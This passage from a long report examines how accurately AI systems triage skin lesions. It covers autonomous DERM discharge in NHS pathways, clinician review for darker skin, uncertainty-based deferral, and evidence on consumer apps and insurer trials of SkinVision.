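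Even if the freed time is used in routine clinics, a false all-clear harms a patient more than a longer wait does. A patient in the queue will eventually see a dermatologist, but one who is wrongly discharged may not come back until the melanoma has spread. The capacity argument is strongest at a trust with very long routine waits and no spare dermatologists, and weak at one where good teledermatology already keeps the queue short. A trust that relies on this argument should decide beforehand which clinics will receive the freed appointments, then check whether waits there fall.

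## Choosing which cases always go to a clinician

A hospital can also have clinicians check only some of the AI's all-clears. In the invented group, checking all of them takes about 370 reads for each extra cancer found, so a selective check would save a lot of time if a small share of the lesions contained most of the missed cancers. That share is hard to identify in advance. Hospitals can select cases based on the lesion, the patient or the AI's uncertainty.

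### Lesions the AI may not assess

Every DERM pathway already has some rules of this kind. Earnshaw and colleagues list the exclusions for Manchester, which cover lesions that are ulcerated, hidden by hair, over 2.3 cm or already biopsied, and lesions on the palms, soles, nails or mucosa (moist linings such as the inside of the mouth). Patients under 18 and patients with four or more lesions are also excluded. Excluded lesions that photographs can't show properly need a face-to-face appointment.

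Some of these exclusions probably make the pathway much safer. Lesions on the palms and soles carry a higher risk of cancer, according to NICE's *Equality impact assessment*, and PanDerm missed many cancers there. But when a photograph is poor, it is usually better to take another one than to refer the case to a dermatologist, who would have the same poor photograph to work from.

These rules exclude about a quarter of lesions in practice (15.6% to 27.4% across studies). According to NICE, the company assumed in its economic model that DERM could assess 81% of people, compared with 90% for teledermatology. The 81% figure looks high, because someone with one eligible mole and another hidden by hair still needs a clinician.

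Failed images add to these exclusions. They affected 17% of lesions in Manchester, but just under 2% in the company's 2025 figures. The Manchester staff were in their first three months and may still have been learning to take the pictures, or the two counts may use different definitions of failure. A hospital that expected 2% and got 17% would need far more dermatologist time than it had planned for.

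Exclusions and refusals together considerably reduce the number of patients DERM can discharge. If DERM could discharge half of eligible patients, but a quarter of all patients were ineligible and 14% of the rest refused an automated decision, as at the two live sites, it would discharge about 3,200 of every 10,000 patients rather than 5,000. NHS England expects DERM to discharge around 30% of cases, close to the 32% in this example.

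The company's claims tend to use the more favourable denominator. The poster by McLauchlan and colleagues claims that autonomous use could prevent nearly nine in ten assessments of lesions that dermatologists diagnose as benign without a biopsy. But the poster covers 150,854 patients, and DERM assessed only 116,419 lesions, so at least 34,000 patients (23%) had no lesion assessed by DERM. If a quarter of harmless lesions are ineligible, autonomous use could prevent only about two in three of these assessments. Skin Analytics also says it has helped hospitals remove the need for up to 95% of face-to-face urgent appointments. Dermatologists reading photographs must have made many of those appointments unnecessary, because a quarter of lesions never reach the AI.

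A hospital can also require that a clinician review every lesion to which DERM gives a particular label. According to Skin Analytics' *Response to the British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2022), lesions labelled actinic keratosis go to the hospital's dermatologists "often but not always". Sending all of them seems safer, since DERM gave that label to an invasive melanoma in Manchester.

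### Mandatory review for black and brown skin

NICE requires a clinician's review for people with black or brown skin because the evidence includes so few of them. Nobody in DERM-003 had black skin, and only 1% of people in DERM-005 did. Of the 1,230 lesions in the Manchester study, 16 were from patients recorded as Asian and four from patients recorded as African. People from Black and Asian ethnic groups account for fewer than 0.5% of UK skin cancer diagnoses, but doctors tend to find their cancer later, and they are more likely to die than White patients diagnosed at the same stage.

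Skin Analytics says that DERM has correctly identified every melanoma, SCC and BCC it has assessed since 2020 in patients with Fitzpatrick skin types V and VI, the two darkest of the six types. The claim is hard to interpret because the company does not give the number of cancers.

Suppose DERM has assessed n cancers in this group and missed none. The highest miss rate m that is still reasonably compatible with that result satisfies

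(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

The left-hand side is the chance of catching all n cancers if the true miss rate is m. For 20 cancers, m is about 14%, so a system that missed 14% of cancers in darker skin would still have a 5% chance of catching all 20.

| Cancers assessed, none missed | Highest compatible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Very roughly, the company's claim may rest on fewer than 50 cancers, if Black and Asian patients had fewer than 0.5% of the 9,742 cancers in its two-year monitoring data. Even with no misses in 50 cancers, the true miss rate could be almost 6%, compared with DERM's overall miss rate of about 2% in the same data. NICE's external assessors took the absence of misses to suggest that DERM is as accurate in black or brown skin as in white skin, and NHS England calls its performance similar. Both may be right, but the data can't rule out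 a miss rate two or three times as high. The data also leave out palms and soles, where people with black or brown skin are more likely to have lesions.

Reaching 59 cancers is feasible only if hospitals pool their data. England diagnoses about 3,500 cancers a month on the urgent skin pathway, of which at most about 17 would be in Black and Asian patients. DERM could not assess all of those. A single missed cancer would raise the number needed from 59 to 93.

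The review is cheap. Between 6% and 8% of the company's NHS cases have type V or VI skin, so the invented group would need about 460 reads, costing under £8,000. But the review will find very few cancers. Patients from Black, Asian or Mixed ethnic groups make up 4.5% of the urgent pathway. If they have only 0.5% of its cancers, about one in 160 of them has skin cancer, compared with one in 18 of all patients. If DERM misses 5% of those cancers and a reader catches 60% of the misses, the hospital needs nearly 4,000 reads to find one missed cancer. A hospital that judged the review only by the cancers it found would probably drop it, but the reason to do it is that nobody knows DERM's true miss rate in this group.

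Someone also has to decide who counts as having black or brown skin. Ethnicity records are too incomplete to rely on, as they were missing or declined for 16% of the Manchester lesions. The experts who advised NICE wanted studies to measure skin tone with a spectrophotometer, which estimates melanin more accurately than the Fitzpatrick scale. NICE describes the evidence as coming mainly from Fitzpatrick types I to III and treats types V and VI as black or brown, so people with type IV skin are not guaranteed a clinician's review, even though little evidence supports an all-clear from the AI for them.

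### Does a reviewer correct unequal performance?

The NICE rule depends on clinicians making up for any weakness in the AI. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024), the best test of how clinicians and AI work together across skin tones, gives some reason to doubt that they will. Its participants were 389 dermatologists, 459 primary-care physicians and other doctors from 39 countries. The study used 364 photographs of 46 skin diseases, spread almost evenly across skin types. For each photograph, participants typed up to three diagnoses, saw the AI's suggestion and then chose whether to keep their list, add the suggestion or put it first.

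Without AI, dermatologists listed the right diagnosis for 38% of the images and primary-care physicians for 19%. Both groups did about four percentage points worse on dark skin (types V and VI) than on light skin. Primary-care physicians who saw mostly or only white patients did seven points worse.

Groh and colleagues used two versions of the AI. One was a real classifier that was right 47% of the time, with similar accuracy across skin types. They made the other by correcting many of the classifier's wrong answers, to imitate a better future system that was right 84% of the time. On the eight main diseases, the 47% version raised the accuracy of dermatologists' first choice from 27% to 36% and that of primary-care physicians from 13% to 22%. But the primary-care physicians gained five points less on dark skin than on light skin, so the gap in their accuracy between the two widened. The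 gap did not widen significantly for dermatologists.

The AI performed similarly across skin tones, so the extra gap came from how the physicians used it. The researchers suggest that generalists have a limited sense of which diagnoses they can rule out in dark skin. In Northwestern University's *Racial bias exists in photo-based medical diagnosis despite AI help*, Groh adds that specialists weigh a suggestion against their own knowledge, whereas generalists tend to accept it when it fits patterns they already recognise. Xu and colleagues' fairness-constrained AI seemed to narrow the gap, though not significantly, so AI help need not widen it.

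When the AI was wrong, physicians replaced a correct first choice with its suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases. For primary-care physicians, 2% of cases could still be about one in seven of their correct answers, because their first choices were right only about 13% of the time. First-choice accuracy fell by 12 percentage points for dermatologists and seven for primary-care physicians when the button for ranking the AI's suggestion first was at the bottom of the list instead of the top.

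These were mostly rashes and other inflammatory diseases, which look quite different from moles. The physicians also had only one photograph and no patient history. The exception was cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a rare cancer that can look like eczema. Dermatologists said they would biopsy this lymphoma significantly less often in dark skin than in light skin, but would biopsy eczema more often in dark skin. A reviewer with the same habits would send back too many harmless cases and too few cancers among patients with dark skin, the group the review is meant to protect.

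NICE asks for review by a "healthcare professional", which could include a GP or a nurse. On this evidence, the reviewer should be a dermatologist, preferably one who regularly sees patients with darker skin. The review also does not help Black and Asian patients whose GPs put them on the routine list.

### Deferral by uncertainty

The simplest deferral rule, selective prediction, goes back to work by Chow in 1970, as *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) notes. It has three steps:

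1. The AI calculates the probability P that the lesion is cancer.
2. Its confidence is P if it calls the lesion cancer and 1 − P if it calls it benign.
3. If the confidence is below a cut-off, the AI gives no answer and a clinician takes the case.

A higher cut-off means fewer errors among the cases the AI keeps but more work for clinicians. *MPD²-Router* (2026), a paper on glaucoma screening, points out that a cut-off ignores whether the clinician is likely to do any better. A method called learning to defer also predicts, from past cases, how likely the clinician is to be right, and sends them the case if that chance is higher than the AI's.

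Here are four invented lesions that the AI would call benign:

| Lesion | AI's confidence | Clinician's predicted chance of being right | With a 90% cut-off | With learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 95% | AI discharges | AI discharges |
| B | 93% | 97% | AI discharges | Clinician decides |
| C | 80% | 90% | Clinician decides | Clinician decides |
| D | 80% | 70% | Clinician decides | AI discharges |

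The AI discharges the patient with lesion D, who has a 20% chance of cancer, because a clinician looking at the same picture would probably do worse. This would be dangerous in practice, since the patient needs an in-person examination or a biopsy.

A triage rule therefore has to treat a missed cancer as much worse than an unnecessary review. Suppose a hospital will accept 200 reviews for each extra cancer found, and its reviewing clinician catches a share r of the cancers the AI clears. If P is the probability that a lesion is cancer, a review is worthwhile when P × r is more than 1/200. When r is 60%, the hospital should review every lesion with P above about 0.8%. If a poor photograph lowers r to 20%, the cut-off rises to 2.5%, and a new photograph would do more good than a review.

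In an autonomous pathway, flagged lesions go to a dermatologist anyway, so a confidence cut-off changes only what happens to the lesions the AI would have cleared. If the confidence comes from P alone, deferring the least certain of those selects the same lesions as lowering the threshold t, except that the hospital can give them a quick image read without booking a clinic visit. To do better than a lower threshold, the system needs information that P doesn't contain, such as a sign that the image is unlike anything in the training data.

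### Tests on skin images

*Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods* (Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) compared five ways of estimating uncertainty. It pooled 92,092 images from 18 sources and tested on 5,920 of them, about 30% of which were malignant. With the most reliable method, which averages several separately trained networks, the AI misclassified 7.4% of lesions. When it deferred the most uncertain 20%, it misclassified 2.5% of the rest, so the deferred fifth contained nearly three-quarters of the errors.

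*Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images* reports a similar pattern. When the system deferred 10% of cases, accuracy on the rest rose from 89.7% to 93.2%. When it deferred 20%, accuracy rose to 95.1%, and by the same calculation the deferred cases contained about 62% of the errors. Sensitivity for melanoma, BCC and SCC also rose among the cases the system kept.

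If the missed cancers in the invented group were as concentrated as the errors in Koole and colleagues' test, 22 of the 30 would be among about 1,300 of the 6,610 cleared lesions. A reader who checked those 1,300 and caught 60% of the cancers among them would find 13, compared with 18 from checking all 6,610. That is a very good result for a fifth of the reads, but the estimate is optimistic. The errors in the tests included false alarms as well as missed cancers, and a cancer that the AI has cleared often looks convincingly harmless.

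Koole and colleagues found that uncertainty generally rose with the number of methods that misclassified an image, but fell on the images that nearly all of them got wrong, where overconfidence peaked. Switching to another method would help little, because all five tended to rank the same images as difficult, though they shared a network design and training data.

Some of the networks' confidence came from irrelevant clues. Almost all the benign lesions with very low uncertainty had a measurement marker in the image, so the networks may have learned to associate the marker with benign lesions. They could then confidently classify a melanoma as benign if it was photographed next to a marker, which is worrying because clinicians tend to measure lesions that concern them.

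Unfamiliar images are also a risk. *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions* warns that the usual confidence scores stay too high even when a picture is poor or unlike the training data. Koole and colleagues saw a more encouraging result with pictures from one Australian hospital, which had white backgrounds instead of the black ones in other sources. Accuracy was lowest on these pictures, but uncertainty was highest, so deferring uncertain cases would have caught many of the errors. They did not run a dedicated test on unfamiliar images, and no clinician reviewed the cases their rule would have deferred. DERM could still give a confident wrong answer for a rare cancer it has no label for, such as Merkel cell carcinoma.

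*L2D-Clinical* (2026) credits Madras and colleagues with showing in 2018 that deferral can improve both accuracy and equality between groups. In Koole and colleagues' data, however, the networks were less uncertain about darker skin, probably because the test set contained almost no cancers in darker skin (none in type VI and three to six in each of types IV and V). An uncertainty rule fitted to those pictures would send fewer patients with dark skin to a clinician, which is the opposite of what NICE requires. Hospitals that adopt such a rule will need to keep the mandatory review as well.

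## How accurate apps are when patients take the photographs

In a hospital pathway, a GP chooses the lesion and trained staff photograph it. App users do both themselves, usually with an ordinary phone camera and no one to check that they chose the right mole. In most studies of the apps' accuracy, clinicians or researchers chose and photographed the lesions, so the apps are probably less accurate at home than in these studies.

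### What changes outside the clinic

A user may photograph a dark, harmless mole and overlook a pale melanoma next to it, or one on their back. A GP can look at the rest of the skin, but an app assesses only what the user photographs. Many app users would never have gone to a GP, so cancer will be less common among app users than among patients who see a GP or are referred.

Patients can find it hard to photograph their own lesions. Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in mobile health for skin cancer diagnostics at home*, asked 50 patients at three Dutch GP practices to try SkinVision before their appointment. Twenty-two managed alone, and 24 needed help from a researcher, friend or relative, mostly because the lesion was in an awkward place. No one could get a result for the other four, because two lesions were around the ear and covered by hair, and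 two had too little pigment for the app to distinguish them from normal skin. The last two failures matter because 2% to 8% of melanomas have no pigment.

People who choose to download an app may do better. Of the 31 patients who took part at home, only two needed the researcher's help with the app, while many of those who came to the practice had trouble with technology. However, people who struggle with phones are often older, as are most people with skin cancer.

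In this SkinVision-funded pilot, the app flagged nine of the ten malignant or premalignant lesions. Only two of the ten were cancers (a melanoma and a basal cell carcinoma), so the pilot provides almost no evidence about how many cancers the app misses.

### The early studies

*Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults* (Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues, 2020) reviews the evidence up to April 2019. It includes nine studies of six named apps, and each study covered between 15 and 199 lesions. Researchers took the pictures in seven studies and used stored images in the other two. Patients chose the lesions in only two of the nine studies.

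Several studies excluded lesions whose pictures could not be assessed or gave conflicting results. At a Dutch skin cancer awareness day, SkinVision could not assess 90 of 199 lesions, even with up to five attempts at each, and the researchers calculated its accuracy from the other 109. A German team took at least three pictures of each lesion and excluded 31 of 195 lesions because the pictures gave conflicting results. Someone who takes only one picture at home would not know that a second might have given a different result.

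SkinVision's accuracy varied widely with the version of the app and the lesions tested. The original version rated 73% of melanomas as high-risk in a study of pigmented lesions, but only 26% of cancers and precancers in a study that included unpigmented ones. A revised version, combined with questions about symptoms, rated 80% of the cancers and precancers in the second study as high-risk, with a specificity of 78%. Freeman and colleagues concluded that people could not rely on the apps to detect all skin cancers, and expected the apps to perform worse in ordinary use.

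A later study by Udrea and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 95.1% for SkinVision, but its selection of melanomas favoured the app. According to Freeman and colleagues, 90 of them came from users whose lesion the app had already rated as medium or high risk. This group therefore excluded any melanoma the app had cleared. The other 48 came from earlier clinical studies. NICE's *Clinical and technical evidence* gives the sensitivity for melanoma as 92.8%, which means the app missed about ten of the 138. If the new version flagged all 90 melanomas from users, it caught only about 38 of the other 48, or 79%.

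### SkinVision on 785 lesions

Sangers and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of a Market-Approved Artificial Intelligence Mobile Health App for Skin Cancer*, tested the SkinVision app in 2020 on 785 lesions from 372 Dutch patients, whose median age was 71. A clinician had diagnosed each lesion before the app assessed it, and study staff, not patients, apparently took the pictures. The researchers compared the app's assessments with biopsy results where available and with a dermatologist's diagnosis otherwise. The company SkinVision gave an unrestricted grant but had no part in the design or analysis.

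The app's sensitivity was 86.9% and its specificity 70.4%. Sensitivity was 91.0% on iPhones and 83.0% on Android phones, so Android users with a cancer or precancer were nearly twice as likely to get a false all-clear.

Specificity was 45.5% for harmless lesions that had looked suspicious and 80.1% for harmless lesions that the researchers had added as controls. SkinVision's *For Healthcare Professionals* quotes the 86.9% sensitivity and the 80.1% specificity but omits the lower overall specificity. The 80.1% is a reasonable guide for people who scan ordinary moles out of curiosity, but people who scan a mole that worries them are likely to get many more false alarms.

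These results can't show how well the app detects melanoma. NICE notes that the study included only six invasive melanomas and six melanomas at the earliest stage, and nobody with either of the two darkest skin types. Most of the lesions the app was supposed to flag were less dangerous cancers or precancers.

### The same app at 6% and 1% prevalence

Suppose 10,000 people each scan one lesion with an app that has the overall accuracy Sangers and colleagues found. The first column below uses the share of cancers in an urgent referral queue, and the second uses a share closer to what one might expect among the general public. The true share among app users is unknown.

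| | 6% have cancer | 1% have cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 521 | 87 |
| Cancers cleared | 79 | 13 |
| False alarms | 2,782 | 2,930 |
| False alarms per cancer found | about 5 | about 34 |
| Cancers per 1,000 people cleared | 12 | 2 |

At 1% prevalence, the app wrongly flags about 34 people for each cancer it finds, so fewer than 3% of the people it flags have cancer. In both columns, the app wrongly clears about 13% of people who have cancer.

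The number of false alarms also depends on which lesions people scan. If everyone in the 6% group scanned only suspicious lesions, specificity would be nearer 45.5% and there would be about ten false alarms for each cancer found. If the 1% group scanned ordinary moles, specificity would be nearer 80.1% and false alarms would fall to about 23 for each cancer found. But people who scan ordinary moles rarely scan only one. If the app's errors are independent, someone who scans five harmless moles at 80.1% specificity has about a two in three chance of at least one false alarm.

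The table also assumes that everyone with cancer photographs the right lesion and gets a result. Suppose instead that 80 of every 100 people with cancer photograph the cancer and 20 photograph a harmless mole, and that the app fails to assess 8% of pictures, as in the Dutch pilot. Then:

- 64 people get a warning about the cancer
- 5 get a false alarm about the harmless mole, which might lead a doctor to find the cancer
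- 8 get no result
- 23 get an all-clear

The figure of 80 is invented, but the example shows how the share of people with cancer who are wrongly reassured could rise from 13% to 23% with no change in the software. Better software would help only the ten or so whose cancer the app assessed and cleared, because for the other 13 the app correctly cleared a different mole.

### More alarms than dermatologists

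A CE-marked app can disagree with dermatologists. *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App* (2022) compared SkinVision with dermatologists and two other AI systems on 1,204 pigmented lesions. The app rated lesions as suspicious 27 times as often as the dermatologists did. Its sensitivity ranged from 41.3% to 83.3% and its specificity from 60.0% to 82.9%, depending on the reference standard.

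The ratio of 27 sounds worse than the specificity because dermatologists flag so few moles when they examine a whole patient. The app's specificity implies that it flagged between 17% and 40% of harmless moles, which would mean the dermatologists flagged only about 1%. The result is a useful warning for people who plan to scan every mole they have, but it is less relevant to someone with one changing mole, which a dermatologist might also find suspicious.

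A false alarm from the app leads to a doctor's visit before any surgery. The seven dermatologists in this study would probably have overruled the app often, because they said they trusted it in only 10 of 114 assessments.

Even at the most favourable figure here, 83.3%, the app misses one in six melanomas, which makes its over-detection harder to accept. When some earlier research was done, a person might have caught these errors. *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection* describes a period when dermatologists checked every SkinVision picture and sent corrections within 48 hours. They now check only the pictures the AI has flagged.

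### Pictures taken by users

The best recent evidence on users' own photographs concerns SkinScreener, an Austrian app. In *Assessment of a Smartphone-Based Neural Network Application for the Risk Assessment*, Kränke, Efferl and colleagues (2025) took a random sample of pictures that users had uploaded in the summer of 2021. Three dermatologists rated 1,428 lesions without seeing the app's results. The app flagged 76.9% of the lesions that the dermatologists considered suspicious (its sensitivity) and cleared 80.9% of the others (its specificity). In an earlier study in a professional setting, its sensitivity was 96.4% and its specificity 94.9%.

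Poor photographs probably explain part of the drop, but the two studies also differed in other ways. Dermatologists chose the lesions in the earlier study. In the later one, nobody had a biopsy, so a "missed" lesion was one that at least two of three dermatologists found suspicious in a picture. Some of these lesions were probably harmless, and the dermatologists would have overlooked any cancer that looked benign in a phone photograph.

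The senior dermatologist later reassessed the 71 lesions that the app had rated low-risk and the panel had not. He decided that the app was right about 22 of them, which would raise its sensitivity to about 83%. But this time he could see the app's answers, which may have influenced him.

The pictures were also better than a typical user's. The researchers excluded blurred pictures, lesions near hair, scars or skin folds, irritated or bleeding skin, and the two darkest skin types. Even so, the app failed to flag nearly a quarter of the suspicious lesions. Kränke and colleagues call such apps reliable for non-professionals, but their results hardly support this. One of the researchers worked for the manufacturer during the study, and another joined the company afterwards.

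### A free tool used in 228 countries

Model Dermatology, the Korean AI that helped the interns in the Seoul trial, is also available on a free website. *Planet-wide performance of a skin disease AI algorithm validated in Korea* (Han, Cho and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,691,032 requests to the site from 228 countries and territories. Nearly half came from Europe and almost a third from Asia.

The researchers could not confirm the users' diagnoses, so they calculated sensitivity from Korean hospital photographs with known diagnoses. They calculated specificity from the website requests by counting every prediction of cancer as a false alarm. This underestimates specificity, because some of those users must have had cancer, but only slightly if cancer is rare.

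The tool lists three possible diagnoses, and the researchers counted a lesion as flagged if any of them was a cancer. Sensitivity was then 78.2%, and specificity was 88.0% in Korea and 90.0% worldwide. When only the first diagnosis counted, as it would for a user who reads only the top line, sensitivity fell to 54.6%, but the share of requests from Korea that were flagged also fell, from 12.0% to 2.1%.

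The 78.2% sensitivity is probably too high for home use, since it comes from hospital pictures. For melanoma it was 73.9%, so the tool listed no cancer for about one melanoma in four. The 90% specificity may also mislead people worried about a mole, because in the hospital pictures the tool listed a cancer for about one in five ordinary moles and a similar share of seborrhoeic keratoses.

Still, the tool did much better than its users. In an online quiz using 240 hospital photographs, people from 138 countries recognised 55.2% of the cancers and 84.3% of the harmless conditions. On the same cases, the AI had a sensitivity of 86.8% and a specificity of 91.0%. This is the best argument for such apps, because the alternative for many people is their own guess. But the argument depends on people remaining doubtful when the app says a lesion that worries them is harmless, and in Xu and colleagues'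 study, lay participants often followed the AI when it was wrong.

### DERM Zero

Nobody appears to have published an independent accuracy study of DERM Zero, the phone version of DERM, as of early October 2026. Skin Analytics' *Introducing DERM Zero* describes it as built on six years of NHS use, and Skin Analytics cites more than 230,000 patients and 20,000 detected cancers. Most of that experience comes from pathways where trained staff took dermoscopic pictures of lesions that a GP had chosen, so it provides little evidence of accuracy on pictures that patients take on their own phones without a dermoscope.

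The company's unpublished figures for ordinary photographs are the closest available. They are a sensitivity of about 98% and a specificity of 51.1%. The table applies these and the other apps' figures to 10,000 people, 100 of whom have cancer.

| | Who took the pictures | Cancers cleared | False alarms | False alarms per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkinVision | Apparently study staff | 13 | 2,930 | 34 |
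| SkinScreener | Users | 23 | 1,891 | 25 |
| Model Dermatology | Hospitals for sensitivity, users for specificity | 22 | 990 | 13 |
| DERM, ordinary photographs | Probably trained staff | 2 | 4,841 | 49 |

The results in the table can't be used to rank the apps because the studies used different lesions and reference standards, and SkinScreener's figures measure agreement with dermatologists. If the company's figures for DERM Zero held in a pharmacy or GP surgery, few users with cancer would get a false all-clear, but nearly half of all users would be referred, with about 49 unnecessary referrals for each cancer found. If patients' pictures are worse than those behind the figures, false all-clears or unnecessary referrals could be more common.

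Before adopting DERM Zero, a provider should ask for results from photographs that patients took themselves. The results should include the failed photographs and what happened to the people the app cleared.

### Chatbots and apps without evidence

People can also send a photograph of a mole to a general chatbot, which was not designed as a skin cancer test. There is little evidence on how well this works. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* (Shah and Agarwal, 2026) tested ChatGPT and three skin apps on 102 pictures from a Stanford collection that covers a range of skin tones. Half showed malignant lesions.

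A test like this can reveal an obviously bad product, but it can't show that a chatbot is safe. Even a system that caught all 51 cancers could have a true miss rate of almost 6%. The pictures came from a research collection, so the test doesn't measure how well users choose a lesion or photograph it. A chatbot's answer may also depend on how the user words the question and which version of the model replies, so a good test result may not hold in another conversation.

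Chatbots also explain their answers, which can make a wrong answer more convincing. GPT-4V's explanations had this effect on lay participants in Xu and colleagues' study. A chatbot's reassurance is not a good reason for someone with a changing mole to avoid seeing a doctor.

App stores offer little protection against poor products. One of the popular apps that Shah and Agarwal tested, "Rash Detector", came from a company called I Lov Guitars. Several years earlier, the US Federal Trade Commission had fined the marketers of the apps MelApp and Mole Detective for deceptive claims about assessing melanoma risk, according to Freeman and colleagues. Both apps left the market. In one British study, MelApp could not assess 14 of 35 lesions, and only two of the other 21 were melanomas.

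Apps could be officially approved without published evidence. TeleSkin's skinScan had a CE mark and was on sale in Europe, but Freeman and colleagues found no peer-reviewed study of it. At that time, manufacturers could put the mark on such apps without an outside inspection. The rules have since become stricter, but users still can't learn from a CE mark how many melanomas an app misses in photographs taken by people like them.

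Specialists still doubt the apps' accuracy. In Memorial Sloan Kettering's *A Warning Against Using Phone Apps To Detect Skin Cancer*, Rotemberg, a researcher who develops AI for melanoma detection, says that the commercial apps her team tested did not do very well on average. *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma*, a 2026 review, concludes that the evidence doesn't support using apps alone to diagnose melanoma, and cites studies in which apps rated nearly 30% of melanomas as low-risk. The review relies partly on Freeman and colleagues' findings, which are too old to show how accurate today's apps are. But an app's maker should have to show that its current version does better, using photographs that ordinary users took.

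## What patients do with an app result and how it affects health services

An app affects someone's care only if it changes what they do. If it misses a melanoma, the person loses nothing by it if they still keep their GP appointment, but cancelling the appointment may delay their diagnosis by months.

| App result | What the user does | If the lesion is cancer | If the lesion is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
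| High risk | Sees a doctor | A doctor may find it earlier | An unnecessary visit, perhaps a biopsy |
| High risk | Does nothing | The warning is wasted | Worry, but no cost to the health service |
| Low risk | Stays at home | A delay, if they would otherwise have gone | A saved visit, if they would otherwise have gone |
| Low risk | Sees a doctor anyway | A doctor may still find it | No visit saved |

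### One insurer's 2.2 million customers

In 2019 the Dutch health insurer CZ offered the SkinVision app free to 2.2 million adults. Fewer than 1% of them got a result from it. *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection* compares the insurance claims of 18,960 users with those of 56,880 customers who did not use the app. The researchers matched each user to three non-users by age, sex, socioeconomic status, area, other illnesses and history of skin cancer.

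| People with a dermatology claim, per 1,000 | App users | Matched non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer | 41 | 31 |
| Precancer | 21 | 16 |
| Moles | 45 | 12 |
| Other benign growths | 14 | 5 |
| Unrelated skin problems | 53 | 49 |

Per 1,000 people, about 14 more users than non-users had a claim for cancer or precancer, and about 42 more had a claim for a benign lesion. That is three extra people with a benign lesion for each extra person with cancer or precancer. Per 1,000 people, GPs also billed for 75 biopsies or excisions among users and 34 among non-users, and hospitals removed four times as many benign lesions from users.

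The researchers put the cost at €2,567 for each extra person found to have a cancer or precancer. About €720 of this was for treating the cancers and precancers. They attribute the other €1,843 to benign lesions, but their formula for that figure also includes the price of the app. Judging by their average costs, benign lesions account for only about €700 of the €1,843 and the app for about €1,100. In their simulation, even an app that made no mistakes would cost €1,119 per extra detection.

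### What users did after each result

About 37% of users had at least one high-risk result. Of these users, 9.1% had a claim for cancer or precancer and 9.9% had one for a benign growth, so at least four in five had no dermatology claim for any growth that year. They did not necessarily ignore the warning, since a GP may have reassured many of them and the data did not include ordinary GP visits. A panel of dermatologists had also reviewed the pictures and downgraded a third of the AI's high-risk results.

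Low-risk results did not reassure everyone. Among people who had only low-risk results, 3.5% had a claim for a benign growth, compared with 1.7% of their matched non-users. I calculate from the published counts that this group accounts for just over a quarter of the extra people with benign claims among app users.

 

### Worried people choose to use the app

These comparisons can't show how much of the difference the app caused. People probably opened it because a spot worried them. Wakkee points out in *Kunstmatige intelligentie in de zorg voor huidkankerpatienten* that the non-users had also been offered the app but hadn't used it. Many of them may therefore have had nothing to check. Matching people by age and postcode doesn't account for whether they have a changing mole.

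Claims for unrelated skin problems were similar in both groups, so users were not simply people who see dermatologists about every skin problem. They could still have been more worried about their moles. Most of the extra cancers and precancers were among people with high-risk results, but this doesn't show that the app led to their detection. Any reasonably accurate test would put people with cancer in the high-risk group, even if nobody acted on the result.

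Selection may also have worked in the opposite direction. Among people who had already had a skin cancer or precancer, app users had fewer cancer claims than non-users. They also had fewer claims for unrelated problems, which a mole-checking app is very unlikely to have prevented.

### The DSW trial

A randomised trial can deal with this problem, because everyone in it has volunteered, whether or not they are offered the app. The Erasmus MC team ran one, SPOT, among customers of another Dutch insurer, DSW. They invited about 226,000 adults in 2021, and 19,009 took part. DSW and SkinVision funded the trial. The team has reported the first 12 months in a preprint, *The impact of a SmartPhone applicatiOn for skin cancer risk assessmenT*, and at a 2026 congress covered in MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps*.

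| After 12 months | Offered the app (11,473 people) | Usual care (7,536 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Any skin cancer | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Melanoma | 0.26% | 0.31% |
| Claim for a benign lesion | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| Average cost per person | €63 | €47 |

In this trial, the app led to more dermatology care for benign lesions, with about 13 extra people per 1,000 having a claim. The researchers had predicted in their entry in the Dutch trial register, Onderzoek met Mensen, that these claims would fall. SkinVision says in its *Response to media coverage about the study by UZ Gent* that the app prevents unnecessary doctor visits. The trial does not support this for dermatology care, but the app could still have saved some GP visits, which the claims would not show.

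It is unclear whether the app increases the number of people diagnosed with skin cancer. The difference of four people per 1,000 could be due to chance, as the confidence interval runs from about one fewer to eight or nine more. If the difference is real, the extra €16 per person comes to roughly €4,000 for each additional person diagnosed. The usual-care group included 180 people with skin cancer according to the December slides by Wakkee (2025), *Kunnen we AI inzetten voor het beoordelen van verdachte huidafwijkingen*, but 171 according to the preprint.

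The trial's differences are smaller than those in the CZ study partly because it counts everyone who was offered the app, including people who never opened it. If only half of them used it, for example, the 13 extra people with benign claims per 1,000 offered the app would mean about 26 per 1,000 users. That is still fewer than the 42 in the CZ study, which suggests self-selection explains some of the earlier result.

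In Wakkee's slides, 6.6% of volunteers in the usual-care group had a claim for cancer or precancer, compared with 2.5% of customers who did not respond to the invitation. The app cannot have caused this gap, because the usual-care group did not have it. Some volunteers probably joined because they already had a suspicious spot.

Wakkee also suspects that taking part prompted people in the usual-care group to get their skin checked. The researchers had told participants the study's purpose and advised them to see their GP about any lesion that worried them. If this advice worked, the trial underestimates how many cancers the app would find among people who don't get it. But it's hard to know how much difference the advice made, since every group in the trial received it.

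*Effect of a Skin Self-monitoring Smartphone Application on Time to Physician Consultation* (Walter, Pannebakker and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of an app that prompted people at increased risk of melanoma to check their skin every month. There was no significant difference in consultations or psychological harm among the 238 participants, but the trial was small and could have missed a modest effect.

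### More detections and fewer deaths

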